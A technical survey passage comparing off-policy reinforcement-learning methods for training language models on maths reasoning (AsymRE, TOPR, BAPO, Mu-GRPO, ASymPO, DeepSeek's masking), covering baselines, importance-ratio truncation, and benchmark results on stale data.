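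Results from Le Roux and colleagues also suggest that stale failures contain useful information, as long as something other than the baseline limits their influence. Their method does this by reducing the weight of failures that the learner has become unlikely to produce. With this method, accuracy on school maths was highest when the baseline and the mix of data gave successes only 10–20% of the weight, and it fell markedly once their share passed 50%. A baseline equal to the average reward gives successes exactly 50%, so AsymRE's lower baseline always gives them more. AsymRE relies on that lower baseline to limit the influence of stale failures, and so loses some of the information in them.

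If the shift is mainly a regulariser, other regularisers should also work. Yao and colleagues tested one that keeps the average reward as the baseline and penalises the squared change in each answer's log-probability. They report that it also worked on stale data. This supports the regulariser explanation, although they present learning curves and do not directly test the two explanations.

An engineer who thinks of the shift as a discount on failures would set it according to how stale the failures are. One who thinks of it as a regulariser would set it according to how far the learner can safely move before the next refresh, and might prefer a penalty that adapts to the distance between π and μ.

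### Lower baselines as pessimism

Cao and colleagues connect the shift to pessimism, a standard principle for learning from a fixed dataset. A learner that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, and the overestimates are worst where data is sparse. A pessimistic learner therefore discounts options that the data barely covers.

One version of AsymRE adds a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model. Under some technical conditions, training this version amounts to solving a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The learner's best strategy is to stick to answers that the data covers well.

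The game leads to a better guarantee. With the group mean as the baseline, the bound on the final loss of reward requires μ to cover every policy the learner could represent. With the lower baseline, the learner does nearly as well as any policy that μ covers well, even if μ covers others badly. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

This proof depends on a KL penalty that the original AsymRE lacks. Cao and colleagues also prove that, without such a penalty or full importance weights, the update generally changes even an optimal policy. In the three-answer example, if a learner has already put nearly all its probability on the best answer, the expected step at V = 0.2 is 0.08 − 0.14 = −0.06 for that answer and +0.16 for the second-best. The stale data therefore moves the learner away from the optimum until μ catches up.

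Their theory also implies that the shift should shrink as the amount of data grows. With 8 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, their formula gives a shift of about 0.004, far smaller than the 0.1 that worked in the language-model runs. Such bounds are a better guide to how the shift should scale than to its exact size, but a constant shift looks hard to justify for very large datasets.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, arrive at a lower baseline from a different loss. Their loss has no importance weights and penalizes the squared log-ratio between π and μ with strength λ. A common target for this kind of training multiplies each answer's probability under μ by exp(A/λ), where A is the advantage, and normalizes the result. They show that their loss's target is more cautious than this when the average of exp(A/λ)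 over μ is above 1, and more aggressive when it is below 1. The baseline determines which case applies.

When the baseline is the exact average reward, the average of exp(A/λ) is at least 1, but it equals 1 when all rewards are the same, which leaves no margin for error. Sakhi and colleagues therefore set the baseline to the group mean minus λ, which multiplies the average by e, or about 2.7. In their experiments, training was less sensitive to the choice of λ and more stable at larger lags than with OAPL, which uses the same loss with a different baseline. AsymRE also lowers the baseline, but here the shift equals the penalty strength λ and needs no separate tuning.

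### Tests by other groups

Yao and colleagues ran AsymRE on school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, using a shift of −0.1. Arnal and colleagues had refreshed μ at intervals; Yao and colleagues also tried a constant delay between generating and using each batch, as happens when rewards arrive late, and found that AsymRE was effective there too.

Lei and colleagues included an adaptation of AsymRE in their tests of MinPRO on Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a lag of 32 to 47 updates.

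| Benchmark | GRPO | AsymRE adaptation | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 82.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 36.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 30.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.2 | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| Olympiad problems | 40.4 | 43.8 | 56.5 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 | 33.6 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.4 | 59.4 |

The lower baseline raised the average by 2 points but lowered the scores on all three competition sets at the top of the table. At a lag of 64 to 79 updates, the improvement shrank to 0.2 points, with averages of 47.2 for the adaptation and 47.0 for GRPO. Lowering the baseline alone did much less here than a correction based on importance ratios.

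However, the comparison tests a modified version of AsymRE. Lei and colleagues place the baseline halfway between the group's mean reward and its lowest reward, then divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. On the 0/1 scale, this puts the baseline 0.125 below the mean if 2 of 8 answers are correct and 0.375 below if 6 are, compared with a constant 0.05 in the runs of Arnal and colleagues. The pull towards μ is therefore much stronger, especially on easy prompts. The adaptation still discounts failures when rewards within a group differ, but when they are all the same it does not lower the baseline, so it lacks the extra imitation that the original adds in such groups.

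Lei and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, 10⁻⁶, which is about 17 times that of Arnal and colleagues. The learning rate times the average lag, a crude measure of how far π had drifted from μ, was about five times as large as in the original runs. A constant shift of 0.05 might have done better or worse under these conditions. Testing several shifts at the same lag and learning rate would show whether the weak result comes from the method or from the adaptation.

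## Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE: weighting only the failures

AsymRE limits the influence of stale failures with one number, the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues limit each failure separately. Their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), gives every success its full weight, as supervised fine-tuning does, and multiplies each failure by its importance ratio, capped at 1. The expected update is

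Σ μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) over the successes + Σ μ(y) min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) r(y) ∇log π(y) over the failures

with rewards of +1 and −1 and, in the basic version, no baseline. A wrong answer that has become ten times rarer under the learner than under μ therefore counts a tenth as much.

In the two-answer model, suppose again that μ gave the correct answer C and the wrong answer W a probability of 0.5 each, and that the learner now gives them 0.8 and 0.2. A sample of C has a weight of 1 and raises C's logit by 0.2. A sample of W is weighted by its ratio, 0.4, so it lowers W's logit by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, whereas plain REINFORCE would lower it by 0.8. Once π(W) has fallen to 0.01, the ratio is 0.02 and a sample of W lowers the logit by only about 0.02. Since μ draws W half the time, these samples lower W's logit by 0.0099 on average, the same as fresh samples would, while plain REINFORCE would lower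 it by fifty times as much.

TOPR does not down-weight successes. If the learner had drifted the other way and gave C a probability of only 0.01, an update with an importance weight of 0.02 would barely raise that probability. REINFORCE on fresh samples has the same weakness, because the learner would rarely generate C. With TOPR, a stale sample of C raises its logit by 0.99.

### One formula with four limits

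Le Roux and colleagues place TOPR in a family of methods. Each member restricts the ratio to a range, from a⁺ to b⁺ for successes and from a⁻ to b⁻ for failures:

Σ μ(y) clip(π(y)/μ(y), a⁺, b⁺) r(y) ∇log π(y) over the successes + Σ μ(y) clip(π(y)/μ(y), a⁻, b⁻) r(y) ∇log π(y) over the failures

The table gives the limits for five methods and the weights that result for four samples.

| Method | a⁺ to b⁺ | a⁻ to b⁻ | Success, ratio 0.02 | Success, ratio 1.6 | Failure, ratio 0.4 | Failure, ratio 3 |
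|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 1 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weights | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Truncated importance weights | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

PPO does not fit the formula, because its clipping removes a gradient instead of capping its weight. With ε = 0.2, its weights for the four samples would be 0.02, 0, 0 and 3. It gives no weight to the two samples whose probabilities have already moved in the right direction, and the largest weight to a failure that has become more likely.

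The upper limits control noise, as in the two-sided truncation described earlier, and they can differ from 1. The version of TOPR that Lu and colleagues built into ROLL Flash has an adjustable cap on failures and can use an advantage in place of the raw reward. TOPR was one of the methods they tested when they found that asynchronous training can match synchronous training.

### Why the lower limit for failures has to be zero

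The choice of a⁻ determines whether the objective has a maximum. Le Roux and colleagues define the objective behind the update as the sum of μ(y) T(w) r(y) over all answers y, where w is the ratio π(y)/μ(y) and T is a taper function. T(w) equals w between the lower limit a and the upper limit b, a(1 + log(w/a)) below a, and b(1 + log(w/b)) above b.

A failure with reward −1 contributes −μ(y) T(w) to the objective. If a⁻ is 0, then T(w) = w for all ratios up to 1, and the contribution reaches its maximum of zero when the learner never gives the answer. If a⁻ is 0.1, T is −0.13 at a ratio of 0.01 and falls by another 0.23 each time the ratio shrinks tenfold. Because of the minus sign, the contribution then grows without bound as the ratio approaches zero. A small positive a⁻ therefore slows the unbounded growth seen in plain REINFORCE but does not prevent it.

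Successes don't cause this problem. Each success y contributes μ(y)(1 + log w), and because 1 + log w never exceeds w, these contributions sum to at most the learner's true probability of a correct answer.

Both parts of the objective also peak at the same policy, one that never gives a wrong answer and keeps the correct answers in the proportions they had under μ. Fine-tuning on successes alone has the same maximum, so the failures in TOPR affect only how fast the learner reaches this policy, provided the policy has a separate logit for each answer and μ is fixed. In the two-answer model, if μ solves a problem with probability p and the learner now rarely fails, TOPR's expected step is about (1 + p)/p times that of fine-tuning on successes. This is 3 times for p = 0.5 and 11 times for p = 0.1, which fits the intuition that failures matter most on hard problems.

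With graded rewards, TOPR's result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the earlier three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, no reward is negative, so TOPR treats all three answers as successes. For a fixed μ, it converges to the same mixture as AsymRE with V = 0, which gives the best answer a probability of only 29%. Like AsymRE, it needs fresh rounds of data to approach the optimum.

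### Tests on a fixed set of answers

The main experiment is the one in which plain REINFORCE collapsed. The training data was a fixed set of Llama 3 8B's answers to school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset, and the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷. Because μ stayed the same, the data became more off-policy with every update. Le Roux and colleagues compared four methods by accuracy on the 1,319 test problems.

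TOPR improved quickly and finished clearly ahead. DPO, trained on up to 16 pairs of correct and incorrect answers per problem, came second. PPO soon stopped improving because most samples had moved outside the range in which it learns. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the share of answers in which the grading program could find no result. The comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage because users normally give it new samples after a few updates. It shows that TOPR can learn more from a fixed dataset, but it doesn't show that TOPR would beat PPO in ordinary training.

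Removing the failures from the dataset kept training stable but led to substantially lower accuracy. The difference came mainly from problems that the model solved rarely or never. TOPR left fewer such problems, which also helps majority voting, since the right answer must come up often to win the vote. On the harder MATH dataset, training with TOPR on 32 answers to each of 7,500 problems nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

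In a further experiment, Le Roux and colleagues trained in several rounds of 50,000 samples, generating new answers with the latest model before each round. As the model improves, most of its answers are correct and repeat what it already does well. They therefore generated 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures. They call this Anna Karenina sampling, after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike and unhappy ones differing. On GSM8K it reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. On MATH it helped less in the early rounds, when correct answers were scarce and discarding any of them hurt training.

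They also trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to judge whether solutions to MATH problems are correct. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and each solution was verified four times, which produced 480,000 training samples.

| Verifier | Correct judgements | Unreadable judgements | Accuracy when its scores weight a vote over 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | – | – | 55.5% |
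| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 32.6% | 34.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, TOPR | 70.9% | 0.9% | 61.5% |

Much of the rise from 32.6% to 70.9% comes from learning to answer in the right format. If these scores count unreadable judgements as wrong, the untrained model was right in about 50% of the judgements the program could read, and the trained model in about 72%. Better formatting alone would have raised the score to about 49%. The remaining 22 points come from better judgement, which presumably accounts for most of the improvement in the vote.

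### Is the truncation necessary?

Full importance weights did as well as TOPR on GSM8K in the default setting, even though importance weights had caused collapses in *Stable Asynchrony*. The software also used gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, here 1.0, and is unrelated to the clipping in PPO. The gradients under full importance weights kept growing during training, and gradient clipping hid the effect.

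Le Roux and colleagues then raised the threshold to 100 and used a dataset with 60% failures instead of about 33%. Training with full importance weights now damaged the model, raising the share of outputs they call "bad reasonings" from 12% to 31%. TOPR also did worse than in the earlier test but still improved on the starting model. Because both conditions changed together, the results do not show which mattered more, but they suggest that truncation helps most when nothing else limits the size of an update.

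Giving successes full weight brings a similar benefit. When successes made up little of the total weight, training lowered the probability of most answers in the dataset, and correct answers became less likely too. TOPR recovered from this, but truncated importance weights did not, because they shrink the update from a success as that success becomes unlikely. When successes had more weight, the two methods performed about equally, and truncated importance weights had the best single result on GSM8K by a small margin. The asymmetry thus seems to make training less sensitive to a poor mix of data without improving the best result it can reach.

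### The effective share of successes

A baseline c changes the weight of a success from 1 to 1 − c and that of a failure from −1 to −(1 + c). If a share p of the samples is correct, the successes then carry

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

of the total weight. Le Roux and colleagues call this the effective proportion of positive examples. With p = 0.5, it is 50% at c = 0, 20% at c = 0.6 and 100% at c = −1, where the failures drop out.

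The experiments varied the effective share of successes from 1% to 100% on two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 samples, one with 10% successes and one with 50%. At a given effective share, accuracy was nearly the same on both datasets, so the effective share predicted accuracy much better than the actual share did. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best range on MATH was about the same. Accuracy was slightly but consistently higher when a given effective share came from the choice of samples than when it came from the baseline. One possible reason at low shares is that the dataset with 10% successes contained more distinct mistakes, since it had 45,000 failures and the other had only 25,000.

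The main GSM8K comparison used no baseline, and about two thirds of its data were successes, so the effective share was about 67%. TOPR still beat the other methods, although this share is far outside the best range. Anna Karenina sampling falls inside the range because it includes at most one success from each of the 7,473 training problems, which limits successes to 15% of a batch of 50,000. Its advantage over uniform sampling may come from this lower share as much as from the variety of the failures.

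Le Roux and colleagues offer several explanations for the low optimum. One is that successes and failures in a batch partly cancel each other's effect on answers outside it, so changes to the policy stay more local. Another is that correct answers come mostly from easy problems, so training on successes concentrates on what the model can already do. At c = 0.6, a problem that μ solves 10% of the time has a total weight of 1.48 per sample, and one it solves 90% of the time has 0.52. If training used only successes, the easy problem would have nine times the weight of the hard one. Le Roux and colleagues found that accuracy seemed to follow how the weight was distributed over difficulty. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives some independent support, finding that weighting prompts unevenly by success rate can help, particularly when training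 from scratch. Its theory suggests generating more answers to prompts that the model almost never solves.

### Why AsymRE moves the baseline the other way

With half the samples correct, TOPR's best range corresponds to a baseline of 0.6 or more, while Arnal and colleagues recommend −0.1, which gives successes 55% of the weight. For groups of 8 answers with one to seven correct, their setting gives successes between 55% and 64% of the weight. Both papers use rewards of +1 and −1, so reward scale does not explain the difference. In the AsymRE runs, a baseline even slightly above the group mean led to collapse.

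*Don't Let Gains FADE* reverses the direction of AsymRE's recommended shift. It discusses AsymRE among methods biased towards failures and gives the shift as +0.01, but Arnal and colleagues recommend a downward shift.

Staleness cannot explain the disagreement. Arnal and colleagues argue that the more off-policy the training is, the lower the baseline should be. They refreshed μ every 250 updates, whereas Le Roux and colleagues did not refresh it at all during a pass and used a learning rate about eight times as high. If the argument is right, TOPR should have needed a lower baseline than AsymRE. Plain REINFORCE in the same set-up as TOPR supports the argument, because it collapsed even though its baseline of 0 was about 1/3 below the dataset's average reward, a wider margin than AsymRE's.

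The taper is a better explanation. Without it, the baseline has to keep the objective from diverging. The taper reduces each failure's weight as the learner becomes less likely to produce it, so the effective share describes only the start of training. Suppose successes start with 20% of the weight. If the average ratio of the failures drops to 0.2, their weight drops from 80 to 16, and the successes' share rises to 20/36, or 56%, about the same as in AsymRE. This takes very little drift, since making each token of a 160-token answer 1% less probable is enough to lower its ratio to 0.2. TOPR with a high baseline therefore learns mostly from failures while they are still typical of the learner, and mostly from successes as the failures go stale.

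The taper also changes the baseline's long-run effect. In AsymRE, the baseline determines which policy training approaches, and if it is at or above the average reward, that policy usually keeps only one answer. In TOPR, any baseline between −1 and 1 only rescales two terms that the same policy maximises. In the idealised setting with separate logits, a high baseline cannot eliminate a correct answer. Le Roux and colleagues derive a related result for weights truncated on both sides, where the baseline affects the expected update only through answers whose ratio exceeds the cap. For all other answers it cancels, as it does with fresh samples. Cao and colleagues' account of AsymRE, in which lowering the baseline adds imitation of μ in proportion to the shift, does not carry over to TOPR unchanged because their derivation assumes no importance weights.

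That makes a high baseline safe, but whether it is useful probably depends partly on how the method weights prompts. TOPR uses one baseline for all prompts, so raising it shifts weight to hard ones. AsymRE starts from the mean reward of each group, which gives successes and failures equal weight on every prompt and gives a prompt solved 10% of the time the same total weight as one solved 90% of the time. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 then gives the easy prompt slightly more weight, 0.44 against 0.28. Some of the benefit that Le Roux and colleagues attribute to failures may therefore come from giving hard prompts more weight.

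No published experiment separates these effects. Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with PPO, DPO and versions of REINFORCE. The November 2025 version of the AsymRE paper adds a comparison with GRPO, in which AsymRE learned faster and reached higher accuracy with 250 updates between refreshes. Running AsymRE's group-mean baseline with and without the taper, at shifts from −0.1 to +0.6, would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the taper should remove the collapse at positive shifts. Any further gain from raising the baseline should also be smaller than in the TOPR runs, because the group mean already evens out the weight of hard and easy prompts.

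### Training on failures alone

Experiments with nearly fresh samples show how much a model can learn from failures when staleness is not a problem. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Xinyu Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, using only the correct answers in one run and only the incorrect ones in another. They also trained on both together, with the correct answers given a tenth of their normal weight. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

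| Training signal | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, successes at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received a reward for a correct answer came within a point of PPO and GRPO on MATH. It also kept the starting model's full pass@256, while training on successes lowered it by almost six points. The AIME figures are less reliable because the exam has only 30 problems, so each one changes pass@256 by 3.3 points. The contrast was sharper for a second model, Qwen3-4B, where training on failures alone raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO, and training on successes alone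 brought no improvement.

The weighted version in the last row fits the results for TOPR. Scaling the successes by 0.1 has the same effect as a baseline of about 0.8, apart from the overall step size. If the success rate was similar on the training and test problems, the effective share of successes rose from about 15% to about 25% during training, close to the 10–20% that Le Roux and colleagues found with stale data.

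In theory, though, the choice should hardly matter with fresh samples, because the baseline does not change the expected update. The difference has to come from effects that the expected update does not capture. Reinforcing a sampled success concentrates probability on that particular answer, and with only 8 answers per prompt, which correct solutions get reinforced depends on chance. Penalizing a sampled failure instead spreads probability over all the alternatives, in proportion to the probabilities the model already assigns them. The training also departed from the theory by making at least four updates per batch of new answers and averaging the loss over the tokens of each answer.

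Zhu and colleagues attribute the stability of training on failures to the fact that the push against a mistake fades once the model stops making it. With stale samples the push normally doesn't fade, but the taper makes it do so. Their results are therefore a reasonable guide to what TOPR can gain from failures, but not to what AsymRE or plain REINFORCE could. The results also depend on the starting model, because making wrong answers less likely helps only if the probability moves to right ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend the weighted version for models that are already strong in the subject, such as the Qwen family.

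The effective share counts all failures alike, although some are probably more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. TOPR's weight does not measure plausibility. It reflects only whether an answer has become rarer since μ generated it, so a near miss and a nonsensical answer both start with a weight of 1. If the failures came from a separate model, that model would be μ, and its probabilities could differ from the learner's by many orders of magnitude even at the first update. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties in that case and leave it to future work.

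## Later methods that treat successes and failures differently

TOPR reduces a failure's weight according to the probability of the whole answer. Several later methods also limit the effect of stale failures, but they attribute the harm to individual tokens, to the text that follows an unlikely token, or to a difference in scale between the two parts of the loss.

### BAPO: clipping limits that adapt

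In *BAPO*, Zhiheng Xi and colleagues examined GRPO runs that became unstable and lost entropy as the data grew staler. Tokens from successes were fewer than tokens from failures and contributed less to the loss. This is partly because the model fails often early in training, and partly because it writes longer answers to hard questions, so failures contain more tokens.

Clipping adds to the problem. Tokens whose importance ratios have moved far from 1 are mostly unlikely ones, so the usual upper limit of 1.2 blocks many rare tokens in correct answers. Xi and colleagues derive the effect on entropy:

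change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A · X)

Here η is the step size, Cov is the covariance over tokens, and X is 1 if a token still has a gradient and 0 if clipping has removed it. Entropy falls when likely tokens have positive advantages and unlikely tokens have negative ones. Rare tokens in successes would counteract this, but clipping often removes their gradients.

They first moved the limits by hand on a 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the upper limit improved performance and countered the fall in entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which lets more rare tokens from failures into the update, hurt performance and made entropy fall faster.

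BAPO adjusts both limits automatically at every update. Let P be the sum of ρ|A| over the success tokens that still have a gradient, and N the same sum over the failure tokens. In simplified form, the method looks for limits that satisfy

P / (P + N) ≥ 0.4

The limits start at 0.6 and 1.2. If the successes' share is too small, the algorithm raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, up to 3.0. If that isn't enough, it raises the lower limit in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9. (The formula in the paper counts clipped failures at the value of the lower limit. Taken literally, raising that limit would make the failures' contribution larger, so the sums presumably have to leave clipped tokens out.)

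Suppose successes contribute 30 units and failures 70. Raising the upper limit to 3.0 admits rare success tokens that contribute another 12 units, which increases successes' share from 30% to 37.5%. Raising the lower limit to 0.66 then blocks failure tokens that contributed 8 units, which increases the share to 40.4%. With these limits, a success token with a ratio of 1.5 counts and a failure token with a ratio of 0.65 is blocked, whereas GRPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would block both.

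BAPO's 40% floor isn't directly comparable to the 10–20% that worked best for TOPR. TOPR's share describes the data before the taper reduces the weight of the failures, while BAPO recalculates its share at every update from the current ratios.

The main test used two models that Xi and colleagues had already fine-tuned on maths. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

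| Model and exam | Before RL | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

BAPO scored highest each time, but its largest lead over GRPO was one exam problem. The gap was larger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 66.0% on MATH after training with BAPO and 58.4% with GRPO. BAPO also did better than GRPO at every level of staleness tested, and better than a version with a fixed, higher upper limit.

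### Mu-GRPO: the text after an unlikely token

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei trained on much staler data. Their method, Mu-GRPO, has four stages. In each stage, the current model generates a large set of answers, and the learner makes 1,024 updates on them (S = 1,024). With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, accuracy levelled off early. Widening the range to 0 to 5 restored early learning but led to collapse later in the run.

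A sharp drop in the average importance ratio of failure tokens was a clear warning sign of collapse. In stable runs, the ratio stayed close to 1. Tian and colleagues therefore looked for failure tokens with a ratio below 0.0001, which they call triggers, and removed different parts of the failures that contained them. Removing only the triggers did not prevent collapse, but removing the non-trigger tokens after the first trigger did. Removing everything after the first trigger, or the whole answer, also prevented collapse.

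For example, in a failed response of 1,000 tokens, the old model might have chosen token 400 with a probability of 0.2, while the learner now gives it a probability of 0.00001. The ratio is 0.00005, so that token has almost no influence on the update. But after that token, the learner may continue much as the old model did, so the next 600 tokens can have ratios near 1. GRPO gives each of them a weight of about 1, but the exact weight, which includes the ratios of the preceding tokens, is 0.00005. GRPO therefore pushes these tokens down 20,000 times too hard, in a context that the learner almost never reaches.

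Mu-GRPO keeps the wide clipping range and adds a veto on such failures:

m(y) = 0 if A < 0 and the smallest token ratio in y is below 0.0001, otherwise 1

Each token's term in the objective is m(y) · min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0, 5) A). The veto removes the failure in the example completely but would keep a success with the same ratios. Clipping removes the gradient from tokens in successes when their ratios exceed 5. It never does this for failures because the clipping range starts at 0, so the veto is the only limit on them.

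The veto removed only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average across five models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it removed 15% in the first stage and less than 0.4% in each later stage. The threshold has to be very low, since raising it to 0.1 cut that model's average accuracy from 48.0% to 45.2%.

The table compares average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks after 4,096 updates. The last column gives total training time for fresh GRPO and for Mu-GRPO.

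| Model | GRPO, S = 4 | GRPO, S = 1,024 | M2PO, S = 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, S = 1,024 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 / 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 20.5 / 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 / 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 61.9 / 51.3 |

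Mu-GRPO matched or beat fresh GRPO on four models. On Qwen3-8B it saved the most time but lost 2.1 points, while M2PO lost almost nothing. In an asynchronous system with a lag of up to 1,024 updates, Mu-GRPO scored 47.7% in 17.4 hours on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while GRPO with a lag of up to 4 updates scored 47.9% in 22.3 hours. Some refreshing of the samples still helped, since a single stage of 4,096 updates, all on answers from the starting model, reached only 45.7%.

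Part of the benefit comes from the wider clipping range. At S = 4 the veto never applied, yet Mu-GRPO scored 47.7%, slightly above GRPO's 47.3%.

The mask experiments are good evidence that the text after a trigger causes the collapse in these runs. They are weaker evidence about why only failures need a veto, since every mask applied to failures alone. The argument about unlikely preceding text also applies to successes. Successes probably don't need a veto because training on a success makes its early tokens more probable again, which corrects the problem, whereas each further update on a failure makes it worse.

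### ASymPO and SPO: balancing the loss without μ

BAPO and Mu-GRPO need each token's probability under the old model, so asynchronous systems must store these probabilities and match them to the right tokens and model version. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the learner's own probabilities are enough.

The average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens under the learner, s, is small for a likely answer and large for an unlikely one. With the group mean as baseline and no importance ratios, each answer adds A · s to the loss, where A is its advantage. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the contributions of successes and failures cancel if all the answers have the same s. As failures go stale, their s grows and the contributions no longer cancel.

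Take one success and one failure, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. Both had s = 0.4 when the old model wrote them. Since then, s has dropped to 0.3 for the success and risen to 1.2 for the failure.

| Loss term | Success | Failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| When generated | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Now, uncorrected | 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Now, SPO | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Now, ASymPO | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

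Scaled Policy Optimization (SPO), the simpler remedy, multiplies every failure's term by 0.2. Asymmetric-Scale Policy Optimization (ASymPO) divides each term by the answer's own s:

loss = average of A · s / sg(s)

The symbol sg means the optimiser treats the divisor as a constant. Without it, s/s would be the constant 1 and have no gradient. In the example, the success gets a factor of 1/0.3 = 3.33 and the failure a factor of 1/1.2 = 0.83.

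Equal loss terms can still produce unequal updates, because the update depends on the gradient of s, not its value. Suppose every token in an answer has that answer's average log-probability, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74 in the success and 0.30 in the failure. Without correction, the success raises its tokens' logits by 0.13 and the failure lowers its tokens' logits by 0.35. With ASymPO, these changes are 0.43 and 0.29, so the success has the larger effect. In practice, ASymPO gives less weight to unlikely answers.

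That discount grows slowly, halving a failure's weight only when s doubles, whereas TOPR's weight shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability. ASymPO's gradient is the same as that of A · log s, which for a failure is still unbounded as the probability approaches zero. ASymPO therefore slows the runaway push but doesn't stop it. Unlike TOPR, it also applies the discount to successes, so correct answers that the learner rarely gives lose weight too.

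SPO is closer to AsymRE. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, SPO weights each success by 0.75 and each failure by −0.05. AsymRE would give the same weights, up to a constant factor that can be absorbed into the step size, if its baseline were 0.19 below the group mean. Arnal and colleagues used a baseline 0.05 below the mean on the same 0/1 scale.

Liu and colleagues trained three models asynchronously on 4,000 MATH problems. With the uncorrected loss, training collapsed on all three. This loss is essentially AsymRE with a shift of zero, so the result independently supports Arnal and colleagues' finding that training collapses at that setting. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six maths benchmarks.

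| Model | GRPO | SPO | ASymPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.5 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.1 |

ASymPO's lead on the Llama model comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it scored 15.4% against 10.0% for GRPO. The results show that training without any probabilities from μ can stay stable and roughly match GRPO, but they don't show that it improves accuracy. SPO did about as well as ASymPO on Qwen3-4B, so much of the stability may come simply from giving failures less weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the learner's probabilities may not be enough when μ is very far from π.

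### What large laboratories report doing

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a rule much like TOPR's, but with a hard cut-off. The laboratory trained with GRPO, split each large batch into several updates, and dropped an answer of n tokens from the loss if

A < 0 and (1/n) Σ log(μ/π) > δ

The sum runs over the answer's tokens, and δ is a tunable threshold. If the learner now gives each token of a failure 90% of its old probability, the average is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The rule then drops the answer if δ is 0.1 and keeps it if δ is 0.2. It would keep a success with the same ratios at either threshold. The values of μ come directly from the generation software, so the average includes numerical mismatch as well as staleness.

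DeepSeek reasons, much as Arnal and colleagues do, that a model learns most from its own mistakes. It credits the mask with stabilising some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable. But it used several stabilising measures at once, including reusing the expert choices made during generation, and reported no measurements that isolate the mask's effect. A threshold that works well in one run may also not suit another. In tests of masking and truncation on importance ratios, *Stable Asynchrony* found that the best threshold depended strongly on how off-policy the data was.

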